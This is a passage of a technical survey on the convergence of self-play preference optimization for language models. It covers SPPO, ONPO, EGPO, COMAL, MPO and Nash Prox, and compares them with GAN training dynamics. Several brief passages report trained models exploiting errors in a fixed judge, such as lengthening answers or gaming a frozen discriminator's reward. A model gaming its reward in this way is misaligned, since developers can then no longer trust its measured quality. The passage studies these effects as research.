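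Tang and colleagues prove convergence to the penalized equilibrium if the slope of the penalty rises at least as fast with a response's probability as it does for reverse KL. Forward KL doesn't meet this condition because its slope rises too slowly for responses that the policy makes more likely than the reference model does. They state that it is the only penalty they tested that fails, but chi-squared also fails because its slope rises too slowly for rare responses. Adding some reverse KL to forward KL restores convergence.

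They trained Mistral-7B for three rounds with a judge of only 0.4 billion parameters and tuned the weight of each penalty. The first score below is the AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, corrected for the evaluator's preference for long answers. The second measures how similar a model's answers to the same prompt are, so a lower score means more diverse answers.

| Penalty | Length-controlled win rate | Similarity of answers (self-BLEU) |
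|---|---|---|
| None (SPPO) | 28.5% | 0.758 |
| Chi-squared | 30.0% | 0.739 |
| Reverse KL | 34.2% | 0.691 |
| Forward and reverse KL | 35.4% | 0.714 |

When forward KL was the only penalty, increasing its weight shortened the answers but also lowered the win rate. Tang and colleagues attribute this to forward KL not meeting the convergence condition, but it could also be because forward KL only weakly penalizes raising a response's probability. The benefit of a penalty varied with the base model. The best penalty added almost seven points on Mistral-7B, five on an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model and just over one on Gemma-2B.

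Tang and colleagues argue that the penalty keeps the model from exploiting errors in the judge. When they ran SPPO for more rounds, its length-controlled win rate peaked at 29.2% in the third round and fell to 28.0% by the sixth. Over the same rounds, the uncorrected win rate rose from 29.8% to 31.0% and the answers grew about 19% longer. This is consistent with the model learning to exploit a judge's preference for longer answers, but the length-controlled win rate fell by only about one percentage point.

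Another of their results suggests that the penalty also improved the optimization, as the convergence theory would predict. The judge used to train both models preferred the one trained with forward and reverse KL to the one trained without the penalty 57% of the time. If the penalty helped only by preventing exploitation, that judge should have preferred the model trained without it.

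## Can the final model itself reach the exact equilibrium?

With exact computation, several methods bring the last policy of a run to the equilibrium of the original game, without averaging and without a permanent bias toward the reference model. They change one part of the multiplicative weights step so that the policy responds to its opponent's next policy, or an estimate of it, instead of the current one. Some methods forecast that next policy, and others get the same effect by solving a series of penalized games. The guarantees are weaker than they look, because the best proven rate assumes that every response, even gibberish, ties with the equilibrium, and because in some games the last policy stays easy to beat for an arbitrarily long time.

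### Why looking one step ahead reverses the drift

Suppose a step from π uses the responses' payoffs against some other opponent μ, and let π* be an equilibrium that gives every response positive probability. Every policy ties with π*, so by the earlier calculation the divergence KL(π*‖π) changes by

log Σ π(y) exp(η(Mμ)(y)) ≈ −η · μᵀMπ + (η²/2) · variance

Here μᵀMπ is the payoff of μ against π, and the variance is over the responses' payoffs. In plain self-play, μ equals π, so the first term is zero and only the outward drift remains.

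Now let μ be the policy that one multiplicative weights step from π would produce. This policy beats π by about η times the variance, so the first term is about −η² times the variance. That is twice the size of the outward drift and has the opposite sign, so the total is an inward move about as large as the drift.

The three-response game shows this in numbers. From (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) with η = 1, the plain step leads to (0.178, 0.478, 0.343). If we go back to the starting point and repeat the step with payoffs against that new policy, the divergence falls from 0.122 to 0.117 instead of rising to 0.127:

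| Payoffs used | a | b | c | Change in divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against the current policy | −0.110 | −0.040 | 0.140 | +0.0046 |
| Against the policy one step ahead | −0.088 | −0.066 | 0.138 | −0.0045 |

Response c is about to become more common. This will raise the win rate of a, which beats c, and lower that of b, which loses to c. The corrected step therefore takes less probability from a, which is already too rare, and more from b, which is too common.

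### Optimistic weights and ONPO

Optimistic multiplicative weights avoids computing the next policy. It assumes that the payoffs will change by as much as they did in the last round:

log π_{t+1}(y) = log π_t(y) + η · [2(Mπ_t)(y) − (Mπ_{t−1})(y)] − constant

The bracketed term is the payoff of y against 2π_t − π_{t−1}, a linear forecast of the next policy. Each round needs only one new set of win rates, because the other set was computed in the previous round.

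The first round has no history, so it is a plain self-play step, and the divergence in the example rises to 0.127. The second round lowers it to 0.123. Close to the equilibrium, with η = 1, the divergence shrinks by 4% to 5% per round, whereas plain self-play would increase it by about 4%. At that rate, a hundredfold reduction takes about 100 rounds.

Chen and colleagues prove that optimistic weights converges linearly after an initial burn-in phase. The theorem requires that η times the largest payoff be below one half and that an equilibrium with full support exist, meaning it gives every response positive probability.

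Optimistic Nash policy optimization (ONPO) applies the same idea to language models. The paper that introduced it, *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, uses two models. Each round has three parts:

1. Sample pairs from the playing model and have the judge compare them.
2. Update the base model with these comparisons, using an IPO-type loss.
3. Train the next playing model from the updated base, using the same comparisons again as a forecast of the next ones.

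The theorem for ONPO covers only the average policy, although the implementation outputs the last one. For the average policy, ONPO has a faster convergence guarantee than plain self-play. With a step size of ½, the standard argument bounds the average policy's duality gap by 4D/T after T rounds, where D is the largest KL divergence of any opponent from the starting policy. When D is 100 nats, guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 takes 4,000 rounds, compared with 20,000 under the bound for plain self-play. Guaranteeing a gap of 0.01 takes 40,000 rounds, compared with two million.

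(The published bound has √D in place of D, which cannot be right in general. Suppose a response starts with a probability of e^−100 and wins 60% of the time against all others, which tie with one another. It gains about 0.05 nats per round, so after 1,000 rounds it is still practically absent and the gap is 0.2. The published formula would allow only 0.04.)

### EGPO: two half-steps in the penalized game

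Extragradient preference optimization (EGPO) computes the look-ahead policy instead of forecasting it. Zhou and colleagues adapted it from a 2021 algorithm by Shicong Cen, Yuting Wei and Yuejie Chi, and the extragradient idea itself dates from 1976. EGPO works in the game with a KL penalty of weight β:

log π_half(y) = (1 − ηβ) log π_t(y) + ηβ log π_ref(y) + η · P(y ≻ π_t) − constant

log π_{t+1}(y) = (1 − ηβ) log π_t(y) + ηβ log π_ref(y) + η · P(y ≻ π_half) − constant

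Both lines start from π_t. The first is the ordinary penalized step, and its result serves only as the opponent in the second. Each round therefore needs two sets of win rates.

In the penalized game, the ordinary step converges only if η is no more than about 2β when β is small. With the look-ahead, η no longer has to shrink with β, because the look-ahead cancels the drift that the penalty would otherwise have to outweigh. Zhou and colleagues prove that the divergence from the regularized equilibrium after T rounds is at most (1 − ηβ)^T times its starting value. In the three-response game with β = 0.1, this guarantees a hundredfold reduction in about 320 rounds, compared with 470 for the ordinary step. With β = 0.01, the figures are about 3,200 and 46,000.

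EGPO can also get within any chosen distance of the original equilibrium. Suppose there are n responses and the reference policy is uniform. Every opponent is then within log n nats of the reference, so the regularized equilibrium loses to any opponent by at most β log n. To reach a duality gap of ε, Zhou and colleagues set β = ε/(4 log n). The penalty then contributes at most ε/2 to the gap, and training has to bring the rest below ε/2. This works in every preference game and takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/(ηε), up to logarithmic factors. But the run stops improving once it reaches the regularized equilibrium, so getting closer to the original one requires a smaller β and more training.

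The theorem also limits η to 1/(β + 2n + 1), so the guaranteed number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of responses. This hardly matters for three responses, but it makes the bound meaningless when the responses include all possible strings. The limit is probably stricter than necessary for exact updates, since payoffs stay between −½ and ½ for any number of responses.

Each half-step of EGPO is equivalent to a single gradient step on an IPO-type loss, so there is no inner minimization to approximate. This equivalence holds only if the two responses in each pair come from a uniform distribution over all responses, while the opponent's response comes from the current policy. Uniform sampling removes the factor that makes the probabilities of rare responses grow slowly under a plain policy gradient. But a uniformly random string is almost always gibberish, and Tiapkin, Calandriello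 and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, object that such sampling is impractical for language models. In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues instead sampled from the current model at a high temperature, which makes its outputs more varied.

### Solving a penalized game, then moving the reference

The proximal point method, which dates from the 1970s, takes a different route to the same correction. It finds the equilibrium of the game with a KL penalty toward the current policy, makes that equilibrium the new reference, and repeats. Each new policy is its own best response in the penalized game, so it satisfies

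log π_{t+1}(y) = log π_t(y) + P(y ≻ π_{t+1})/β − constant

This is a multiplicative weights step of size 1/β, except that the win rates are against the new policy itself. Solving the penalized game finds the opponent's next policy exactly, so the method does not need to forecast it. EGPO's half-step can be seen as an estimate of the same policy that takes less computation.

The equation also shows why the method cannot spiral outward. If we average it over π_{t+1}'s own responses, whose win rates average one half, we get the constant. If we then average over an equilibrium π*, we get

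KL(π*‖π_{t+1}) = KL(π*‖π_t) − KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t) − (1/β) · π*ᵀMπ_{t+1}

The last two terms can only lower the divergence, because no policy beats π*. So whenever the policy changes, it moves closer to the equilibrium, for any β. This part of the argument does not need full support.

Here is the method on the three-response game with β = 0.1:

| Penalized games solved | Policy (a, b, c) | Divergence from the equilibrium | Worst win rate |
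|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.200, 0.500, 0.300) | 0.122 | 36.0% |
| 1 | (0.275, 0.280, 0.445) | 0.021 | 47.1% |
| 2 | (0.359, 0.239, 0.402) | 0.0042 | 47.5% |
| 3 | (0.380, 0.258, 0.362) | 0.0008 | 49.3% |

With a fixed reference, training would stop at the second row. The divergence falls about fivefold each time, but the worst win rate improves unevenly because the policy still circles the equilibrium while approaching it. A developer who watched only the win rate might conclude after the second game that moving the reference had stopped helping.

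With a smaller β, the outer loop has fewer penalized games to solve, but the previous section showed that each game needs many more inner rounds. Near this equilibrium, solving one game leaves 96% of the divergence at β = 1, 19% at β = 0.1 and 0.2% at β = 0.01.

### DeepNash, COMAL and MPO

This method had a prominent success before anyone applied it to language models. In 2022, Julien Perolat and colleagues, whom Liu and colleagues cite, used it to train DeepNash, a program for Stratego, a board game in which players cannot see what each other's pieces are. DeepNash's algorithm adds the penalty to the rewards, trains until the policy settles, and then moves the reference.

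DeepNash shows that the idea can work at scale, but not that the convergence guarantee still holds there. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *NashPG* that the algorithm's convergence result assumes an exact solution in every round, which neural networks do not provide. They also cite a 2025 comparison by Rudolph and colleagues in which the algorithm did worse than ordinary policy gradients on benchmark games with hidden information. Yu and colleagues suspect that the inner training method is responsible, not the moving reference. Their own algorithm keeps the moving reference but uses standard policy gradients. They prove convergence for an idealized version and claim no guarantee for the practical one.

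COMAL, from Liu and colleagues, applies the method to preference games. It uses the outer loop in the table and solves each penalized game with INPO. The penalty weight can change from round to round and never has to shrink. Liu and colleagues prove that the last policy converges to an equilibrium of the original game if some equilibrium gives positive probability to every response the starting model can produce. The theorem doesn't give a convergence rate.

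An extension allows approximate inner solutions if their error shrinks like 1/t⁴ in outer round t. The inner loop converges linearly, so the number of inner rounds needed grows only like log t. However, for the three-response game, the theorem's sufficient condition requires an inner error of about 10^−24 even in the first round, which is probably far smaller than the method needs.

*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (MPO; Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses the same outer loop and calls the reference a magnet. Its inner update maximizes the win rate minus two penalties, one for distance from the magnet and one for distance from the current policy. With a small enough step, this update converges linearly to the equilibrium of each penalized game. Those equilibria then converge to an equilibrium of the original game, provided the starting policy gives every response positive probability. Since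 it is hard to tell when a large model has reached the inner equilibrium, the practical version moves the magnet after a fixed number of iterations.

### Nash Prox: the same device with a fixed target

Tiapkin and colleagues use a moving reference for another purpose. Their method, Nash Prox, permanently penalizes distance from the original reference model, with weight β, and adds a second penalty for distance from a recent version of the policy. The second penalty vanishes once the policy stops moving, so the method still converges to the regularized equilibrium rather than the original one.

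The extra penalty makes each inner game easier to solve. For plain self-play with a neural network, Tiapkin and colleagues could prove convergence only when β was large enough, and the extra penalty removes that condition. If its weight is β/s, each outer round divides the bound on the divergence by 1 + s/2, down to a floor that depends on the inner errors. A larger s speeds up the outer loop but weakens the extra penalty.

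In practice, Nash Prox replaces the outer loop with an exponential moving average of the model's past weights, and the second penalty pulls the model toward the policy defined by the averaged weights. Nash-EMA also keeps such an average but uses it as the opponent, whereas Nash Prox uses the current model as the opponent and the average only to slow the model's movement.

### How the guarantees compare

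The table assumes exact win rates and freely adjustable probabilities.

| Method | Target | Policy that converges | Proven speed | Inner optimization in each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic weights | Original equilibrium | Last | Linear after a burn-in, with a full-support equilibrium | No |
| ONPO | Original equilibrium | Average | Gap proportional to 1/T | Yes, two losses |
| EGPO | Regularized equilibrium | Last | Linear; a gap of ε in the original game after about 1/ε rounds | No |
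| COMAL | Original equilibrium | Last | No rate | Yes, a whole penalized game |
| MPO | Original equilibrium | Last | Linear within each penalized game, no overall rate in the convergence theorem | Yes, a whole penalized game |
| Nash Prox | Regularized equilibrium | Last | Linear in outer rounds | A whole penalized game in theory, one gradient step in practice |

Similar tables in the papers disagree about how quickly MPO reaches the original equilibrium. Zhou and colleagues list it as converging eventually, with no bound on the time. Chen and colleagues, three of whom developed EGPO, list it as reaching a gap of δ after about 1/δ² rounds. Wang and colleagues prove that MPO converges to this equilibrium, but their theorem does not include a rate.

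A second discrepancy concerns the ordinary penalized step, the baseline that EGPO is meant to improve on. Zhou and colleagues' table lists it as converging at a rate of 1/T, and only on average, but Liu and colleagues had already proved that its last policy converges linearly if the step is small enough. Zhou and colleagues' own simulations fit the linear result better, since the ordinary step did about as well as EGPO when β was large. Both methods can therefore converge linearly, and EGPO's theoretical advantage is that it allows a larger step when β is small.

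### Full support means that gibberish ties

The convergence theorems for COMAL and for optimistic weights both assume an equilibrium with full support. As shown earlier, every response then ties with that equilibrium. Chen and colleagues prove the stronger result that every response ties with every equilibrium of such a game. If one equilibrium π′ gives all responses positive probability, any other equilibrium π must tie with π′. No response beats π, so if any response lost to π, π′ would also lose to π because it sometimes gives that response, which contradicts the tie.

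A language model's output layer gives every string some positive probability, so "every response" includes gibberish. For the assumption to hold, a random string of characters would have to win exactly 50% of its comparisons with the equilibrium policy, which it won't if the judge prefers sensible answers.

For exact updates, the assumption is stronger than the bounded log-ratios that the analysis of INPO assumes, although Liu and colleagues call it mild and much weaker. The penalty automatically keeps the log-ratios bounded, as the previous section showed, but training cannot make gibberish tie, as the assumption requires.

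Even among sensible responses, an equilibrium has full support only by coincidence. Full support requires a policy π with Mπ = 0, so M cannot be invertible. When the number of responses is even, a matrix that is the negative of its transpose is almost always invertible, so a full-support equilibrium almost never exists. When the number is odd, Mπ = 0 almost always has exactly one nonzero solution up to scale, which gives a full-support equilibrium only if its entries all have the same sign. If the payoffs are independent and distributed symmetrically around zero, this happens with probability 1/2^(n−1) for n responses. For three responses the probability is one in four, the same as the chance that preferences set by coin flips form a cycle. For 21 responses it is less than one in a million.

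Chen and colleagues built most of their test matrices around randomly chosen equilibria, which guarantees full support. They note that this assumption can fail for the other matrices. In the tests that adjusted each response's probability directly, optimistic weights still converged linearly on every matrix, so full support may matter more for the proof than for the algorithm.

The proofs assume an equilibrium with full support because the updates can have resting points that are not equilibria. Every multiplicative update keeps a zero-probability response at zero, so a policy that always answers a is a resting point even if b would beat a 90% of the time. A sequence of policies might in principle approach such a point. A full-support equilibrium rules this out for COMAL, because the policy's divergence from that equilibrium never rises, and it would become infinite if any response's probability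 went to zero.

Add a fourth response to the three-response game, a string of gibberish that loses to a, b and c 99% of the time. The equilibrium still mixes a, b and c as before and never produces the gibberish, so neither theorem applies. Other results do:

- Wang and colleagues' theorem for MPO does not assume full support, so moving the reference still leads to the equilibrium.
- A 2020 result by Chen-Yu Wei and colleagues shows that optimistic weights converges linearly after a burn-in whenever the equilibrium is unique, as it is here.
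- The bounds for ONPO's average policy and for EGPO hold in every preference game.

The result by Wei and colleagues involves large constants. According to Chen and colleagues, the bound on the burn-in contains the factor exp(4 log n/ε), where ε here is the smallest probability in the equilibrium. This factor is about ten million even for the original three-response game. The result by Chen and colleagues replaces the exponential with powers of n and 1/ε, but it covers only games with a full-support equilibrium. For optimistic weights, this leaves out games that have several equilibria, none of them with full support.

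### The burn-in, and why convergence can be arbitrarily slow

During the burn-in, the policy may settle into a near-equilibrium among the common responses while a rare response beats that mixture. The rare response's log-probability rises by η times its payoff each round, but this has no visible effect until the response becomes common.

Chen and colleagues' bound on the burn-in contains the factor n²/ε⁶, which alone would be 10^24 if 1,000 responses shared the equilibrium equally. They believe that neither this bound nor their convergence rate is tight, but no analysis can remove the dependence on the particular game. They report that Yang Cai, Gabriele Farina and colleagues proved in 2024 that, for a broad class of algorithms including optimistic weights, the last policy can converge arbitrarily slowly even when each player has only two actions, so for any number of rounds there is a game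 in which the final policy is still poor.

This is consistent with linear convergence, because the rate and the burn-in both depend on the game. In a cycle of three responses, near the equilibrium, each round of optimistic weights removes a share of the divergence equal to about η² times the product of the three winning margins divided by their sum. If one contest is almost even, this share is close to zero.

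A preference game with two responses cannot show the problem, since one response either beats the other or ties with it. Three responses are enough. Let b beat a and c beat b 90% of the time, as before, but let a beat c only 50.1% of the time. Starting from the uniform policy with η = 1, optimistic weights goes through the following stages:

1. In about 20 rounds, c takes over most of the probability and b almost disappears.
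2. Over roughly the next 1,750 rounds, a slowly catches up with c, because its advantage is tiny. Meanwhile b keeps losing to c, and its probability falls below e^−250.
3. Then a overtakes c, and b starts to win against the policy. But b first has to make up everything it has lost.

By round 3,000, b would beat the current policy about 72% of the time, but the policy still plays b with probability below e^−100. With a margin of 0.01 points instead of 0.1, each of the slow stages would last ten times as long. By contrast, the average of the first 3,000 policies has a duality gap below 0.002.

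This happens because the log-probability of b is essentially a running total of all its past payoffs, so a long losing streak takes a long winning streak to undo. The remedy is to use an algorithm that forgets old payoffs, as Cai, Farina and colleagues argue in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*.

A permanent KL penalty partly reduces the influence of old payoffs. In EGPO, the factor 1 − ηβ discounts them, and no response can become more than e^(1/β) times rarer than under the reference. With three responses and a target gap of 0.1, β is about 0.023, so b could not fall below about e^−45. This limit allows EGPO to have a time bound that holds for every game with a given number of responses, but the discount also biases the policy it converges to. COMAL and MPO remove the bias by updating the reference, but the new reference retains all the accumulated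 payoffs.

Another algorithm, optimistic gradient descent-ascent, adjusts the probabilities instead of their logarithms, so a response whose probability has fallen to zero can return as soon as it starts winning. Chen and colleagues note that the method converges linearly even when there are several equilibria. But after each step it has to project the probabilities back onto the set of valid distributions. This is easy for a short list of responses but infeasible for a neural network that defines a distribution over all strings.

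## How far does the comparison with GAN training hold?

Training a generative adversarial network (GAN) can circle its solution for the same mathematical reason as self-play in a preference game, and some of the same remedies work for both. But a preference game always has an equilibrium when the players can choose any policy, while some GAN games have none. The judge in a preference game also usually stays fixed, while a GAN's judge keeps learning.

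A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random noise into samples, such as images, and the discriminator scores how real a sample looks. Training adjusts the discriminator to score real data above generated samples, and the generator to raise the scores of its samples. If both networks are flexible enough, the equilibrium is a generator that reproduces the data distribution and a discriminator that gives real and generated samples the same score.

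### The simplest unstable game

Suppose the payoff is θψ, where the generator chooses θ to make it small and the discriminator chooses ψ to make it large. The solution is θ = ψ = 0. If both players take a gradient step of size h at the same time, then

θ_new = θ − hψ

ψ_new = ψ + hθ

When we square these and add them, the cross terms cancel:

θ_new² + ψ_new² = (1 + h²)(θ² + ψ²)

Each step therefore multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + h²). At h = 0.1, the distance grows by 0.5% per step and by 37% per lap of 63 steps. At h = 0.01, it grows by 3% per lap of 628 steps.

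The same cancellation occurs in a preference game with a fully mixed equilibrium. Because M is the negative of its transpose, a gradient step on the probabilities moves the policy at right angles to its deviation from the equilibrium, which always takes it farther away. Multiplicative weights spirals outward for a similar reason.

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin turn this payoff into a minimal GAN, the Dirac-GAN, in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018). All the real data are at 0, the generator always outputs the number θ, and the discriminator gives a number x the score ψx. When the generator is to one side of the data, the discriminator learns a slope that pushes the generator back. The slope is steepest when the generator reaches the data, so the generator overshoots. If both players update simultaneously, they spiral outward, and self-play with a single copy of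 the model corresponds to this case. If they take turns instead, they stay on a closed loop, provided the steps are not too large.

This instability arises only when the real data occupy a thin part of the space of possible samples, as natural images probably do. Mescheder and colleagues cite an earlier proof that GANs converge locally when the data are spread out. So GANs, like preference games, cycle only under certain conditions.

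Larger generators can move from one kind of output to another. *Mode Regularized Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) trained a standard generator on data that formed six clusters around a circle, and the generator moved among the clusters, capturing only one at a time. Iterative DPO behaved similarly in the three-response game. However, a generator that misses some kinds of output may be too small. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) used images with 1,000 combinations of digits and found that reasonably sized networks produced all of them without any special method.

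### What stabilizes GANs

The table compares several remedies on the payoff θψ with h = 0.1. A factor below 1 means that the players approach the solution.

| Method | Long-run factor per step |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous gradient steps | 1.005 |
| Unequal learning rates (0.1 and 0.01) | 1.0005 |
| Alternating gradient steps | 1 |
| Optimism or extragradient | 0.995 |
| Penalty of ψ²/2 on the discriminator | 0.954 |

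The penalty in the last row discourages the discriminator from having a steep slope at the real data. Mescheder and colleagues prove that such zero-centered gradient penalties make GAN training converge locally. Training with a popular earlier penalty, which pushes the slope toward 1, does not converge on their example. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, combine gradient penalties with a loss that compares real and generated samples in pairs. They prove that this combination converges locally, and their model outperforms StyleGAN2 on four image datasets without the usual collection of training tricks.

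Optimism uses the previous gradient to forecast the next one. In *Training GANs with Optimism*, Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues (2017) prove that the final parameters converge when the payoff is bilinear, as θψ is. *Interaction Matters* (2018) strengthens this to exponential convergence with a fixed step size for a class of such games. When Daskalakis and colleagues trained a small GAN to learn the mean of a distribution, optimism removed the cycle, while momentum, extra discriminator training and the earlier type of gradient penalty only narrowed it. Optimism also worked with sampled gradients if the batches were reasonably large. In *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020) caution that noise can undo this convergence unless the algorithm reduces the noise or adjusts its step sizes suitably.

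Another approach leaves training unchanged and uses a moving average of the generator's weights. *The Unusual Effectiveness of Averaging in GAN Training* (Yazıcı, Foo and colleagues, 2018) shows that for the objective θψ, the average still circles the solution, but much closer to it. If one full circle takes 628 steps and the average covers roughly the last 1,000 steps, the average's circle has a tenth of the radius of the original.

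Theory offers little support for averaging in realistic GANs. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) argues that averaging has no tangible benefit when the game lacks convex structure, because the usual proof fails. Yet Yazıcı and colleagues found that a moving average gave consistent gains across datasets and network designs. On a small test problem, it improved even GANs that already used optimism or zero-centered penalties, which suggests that those GANs were still cycling. Uniform averages over long periods sometimes made results worse, because early generators differed too much from later ones.

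The evidence for unequal learning rates is mixed. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) proves convergence to a local equilibrium, but it assumes that the discriminator would settle if the generator stopped changing. This assumption fails in the Dirac-GAN, where a steeper slope is always better for the discriminator unless θ is exactly zero. Mescheder and colleagues found that unequal rates did not help there. On the objective θψ, rates of 0.1 and 0.01 have the same effect as equal rates of about 0.03, so they slow the spiral without reversing it.

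### Missing solutions and false ones

*GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) proves that no equilibrium exists in some GAN games where the generator cannot match the data. In one example, the real data follow a bell curve that is wider than any the generator can produce. Real samples are then relatively more common far from the center, so the best discriminator gives high scores there. If that discriminator stayed fixed, the generator would do better by shifting all its samples outward, but then a different discriminator would be best.

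They also tested three standard types of GAN on two image datasets. After 200,000 generator updates, they froze the discriminator and trained only the generator for another 10,000. At an equilibrium, the generator's loss should not have fallen further. In all six cases it fell quickly while the images became much worse.

Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, found something similar in GANs trained on real images. They measured how the gradients change near the end of training and observed rotation. Most of the trained networks were at stable points, held there by the discriminator's reactions, but the generator could still have lowered its loss if the discriminator had stayed fixed. Since the images scored well, they question whether GANs need to reach an equilibrium.

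Training can also end up on a loop that contains no solution. Hsieh and colleagues add a small term to the bilinear payoff:

xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4)

The added term pushes the players outward when they are close to the origin and inward when they are far away. For small ε, they settle near a circle of radius 1.15. Extragradient and optimistic methods with shrinking steps get trapped there too, although both solve the game when ε = 0. In another example, an unstable loop surrounds a good solution and repels the algorithms before they can reach the solution. In such games, the average over a whole run may settle at a point that is not stationary, where at least one player could still improve with a small change. Hsieh and colleagues leave open whether such loops occur in large GANs.

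### What a neural network does to the preference game

The payoff πᵀMπ′ is linear in each player's policy, so the minimax theorem guarantees an equilibrium. But a network's weights affect its probabilities nonlinearly. If each network could give only one fixed response, a cycle of three responses would leave no equilibrium. Limits on the generator also rule out an equilibrium in Farnia and Ozdaglar's example.

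*Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras, 2019) studies games of this kind, which are bilinear in the players' outputs but not in their parameters. It proves that gradient training can cycle, or can stop at outputs that are not an equilibrium because small parameter changes there have no first-order effect on the outputs. Averaging over the run recovers the equilibrium in some cases, but the average is a mixture of many networks, so a developer would face the storage problem described earlier.

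Berard and colleagues' type of resting point can also occur when a single network plays both sides. Suppose the network has two weights, u and v, and its payoff against a copy with weights u′ and v′ is

½(u² − u′²) − (v² − v′²) + 2(uv′ − vu′)

Swapping the players reverses the sign of the payoff, so the game is symmetric and zero-sum. Self-play changes u in proportion to u + 2v and v in proportion to −2u − 2v, and it converges to u = v = 0 when the step size is below 0.5. But the payoff against an opponent fixed at that point is ½u² − v², so a rival can win by changing u alone. A preference game with four responses can produce this payoff, up to scale, if the response probabilities are a suitable nonlinear function of the weights.

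Such a resting point is a bigger problem in a preference game than in a GAN, because the win rate is the goal and a small change to the model at that point produces a rival that beats it. A GAN's discriminator is only a tool for producing good images, which developers can evaluate separately.

Large networks may avoid some of these problems. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) gives convergence guarantees for games that are convex-concave in the networks' outputs, which include bilinear games. The networks need enough parameters and a suitable starting point, and these requirements are stricter than those for training a single network on an ordinary loss.

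### A judge that stays fixed

Some GANs use a relativistic discriminator, which compares samples in pairs. *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) describes it as estimating the probability that a real sample is more realistic than a generated one by applying the logistic function to the difference between their scores. This is the Bradley-Terry formula. At any moment the discriminator ranks all samples consistently, and cycling arises because the scores change during training. In a preference game, cycling can arise even when the judge stays the same, because the judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

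A model trained against a fixed judge can learn to exploit the judge's errors. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes training a small language model to imitate a stronger teacher, with a discriminator's scores as the reward. When the discriminator was frozen, the small model began exploiting errors in the scores after about 300 steps and wrote responses of up to 1,300 tokens. Training stayed stable for thousands of steps when the discriminator kept learning.

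*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives a formula that helps explain the difference. Up to a constant for each prompt, the ideal discriminator's reward is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the teacher to its probability among the negative examples. If those examples come from the current model, the reward for a response falls as the model overuses it, whereas a frozen judge continues to give the same reward. But updating a preference judge in this way would require new comparisons, because there is no teacher whose responses count as correct by definition.

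A judge that keeps learning also makes training less stable. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) reports that its changing reward destabilizes optimization. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) reports that training commonly cycles between kinds of output and that discriminators commonly forget earlier failures. It counters both problems by keeping past samples in the discriminator's training data.

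### Where self-play is adversarial imitation

The closest link between GANs and self-play is SPIN. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) introduces the method and notes its similarity to relativistic GANs. SPIN needs no preference judge because it treats answers from a fixed dataset as winners and answers from the model's previous version as losers. It then trains the model on these pairs with a DPO-type loss.

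Li and colleagues explain how one network can be both generator and discriminator. In their framework, a reward r first learns to separate the dataset's answers from the model's. The policy then changes to

π_new(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Solving for r gives β·log(π_new(y)/π_t(y)) plus a constant. The change in the model's log-probabilities can serve as the discriminator's score, so a single loss trains both the model and the discriminator.

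SPPO fits the same framework. Li and colleagues count each of the model's responses as a positive example with weight w, its win rate against the current policy, and as a negative example with weight 1 − w. With a squared penalty of weight c on the reward, the best reward for a response maximizes

w·r − (1 − w)·r − (c/2)·r²

The maximum is at r = (2/c)(w − ½). Substituting this into the policy update gives the multiplicative weights step with η = 2/(cβ). Li and colleagues derive INPO in a similar way from pairs of responses, adding a term for the reference model.

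The updates match, but the games have different targets. SPIN's target is a fixed data distribution π*. With exact updates, the logarithm of π(y)/π*(y) is multiplied by 1 − 1/β each round, up to normalization, so at β = 2 it halves and the model does not cycle. SPPO's positive examples depend on the current policy, so its target moves as the model changes. Li and colleagues' convergence theorem assumes a fixed target and covers only the average policy, so it does not rule out cycling in SPPO.

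SPIN has a different instability. *IRIS* (2026) notes that SPIN's training signal weakens as the model approaches the data. *SPACE* (2025) attributes the problem to a loss that depends only on the gap between real and generated answers. Once the two have the same distribution, that gap no longer favors any particular solution. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the size of SPIN's gradients fell from about 10,000 to 0.0001, while the gradients of their own method, which uses a squared loss, stayed between about 10 and 100.

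### Which lessons carry over

Optimism and extragradient carry over most directly, because they correct the rotation that occurs in both kinds of training. The warning about noise also applies, since preference methods often estimate win rates from only a few samples.

The success of gradient penalties in GAN training is weaker evidence for using a KL penalty in preference games. A zero-centered gradient penalty does not change the GAN's solution, because the ideal discriminator already has zero slope at the data, but a KL penalty shifts the equilibrium unless the reference is itself an equilibrium. The GAN result therefore supports updating the reference during training more than it supports keeping the reference fixed.

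Averaging the weights is worth testing because it requires only one extra copy of the model. But Yazıcı and colleagues trained their GANs for up to 500,000 steps, whereas a preference run with a few large rounds may not complete even one cycle. In that case, the average would mostly lag behind the current model. Unequal learning rates have no direct counterpart when one network plays both sides. The closest equivalent is a slowly changing opponent, as in Nash-EMA.

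Farnia and Ozdaglar's freezing test also applies to preference games. A developer can freeze the final model and train a copy to beat it under the same judge. As with any tested rival, the result gives only an estimated lower bound on the duality gap.

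## If there are several equilibria, which one does training find?

When the judge rates several responses equally good, a preference game can have infinitely many equilibria. Which one training reaches depends mostly on how the starting model divided its probability among those responses. Every equilibrium guarantees a win rate of at least 50% against any opponent, but the equilibrium reached affects the model's style, the variety of its answers and how often it beats weaker opponents.

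### When the equilibrium is unique

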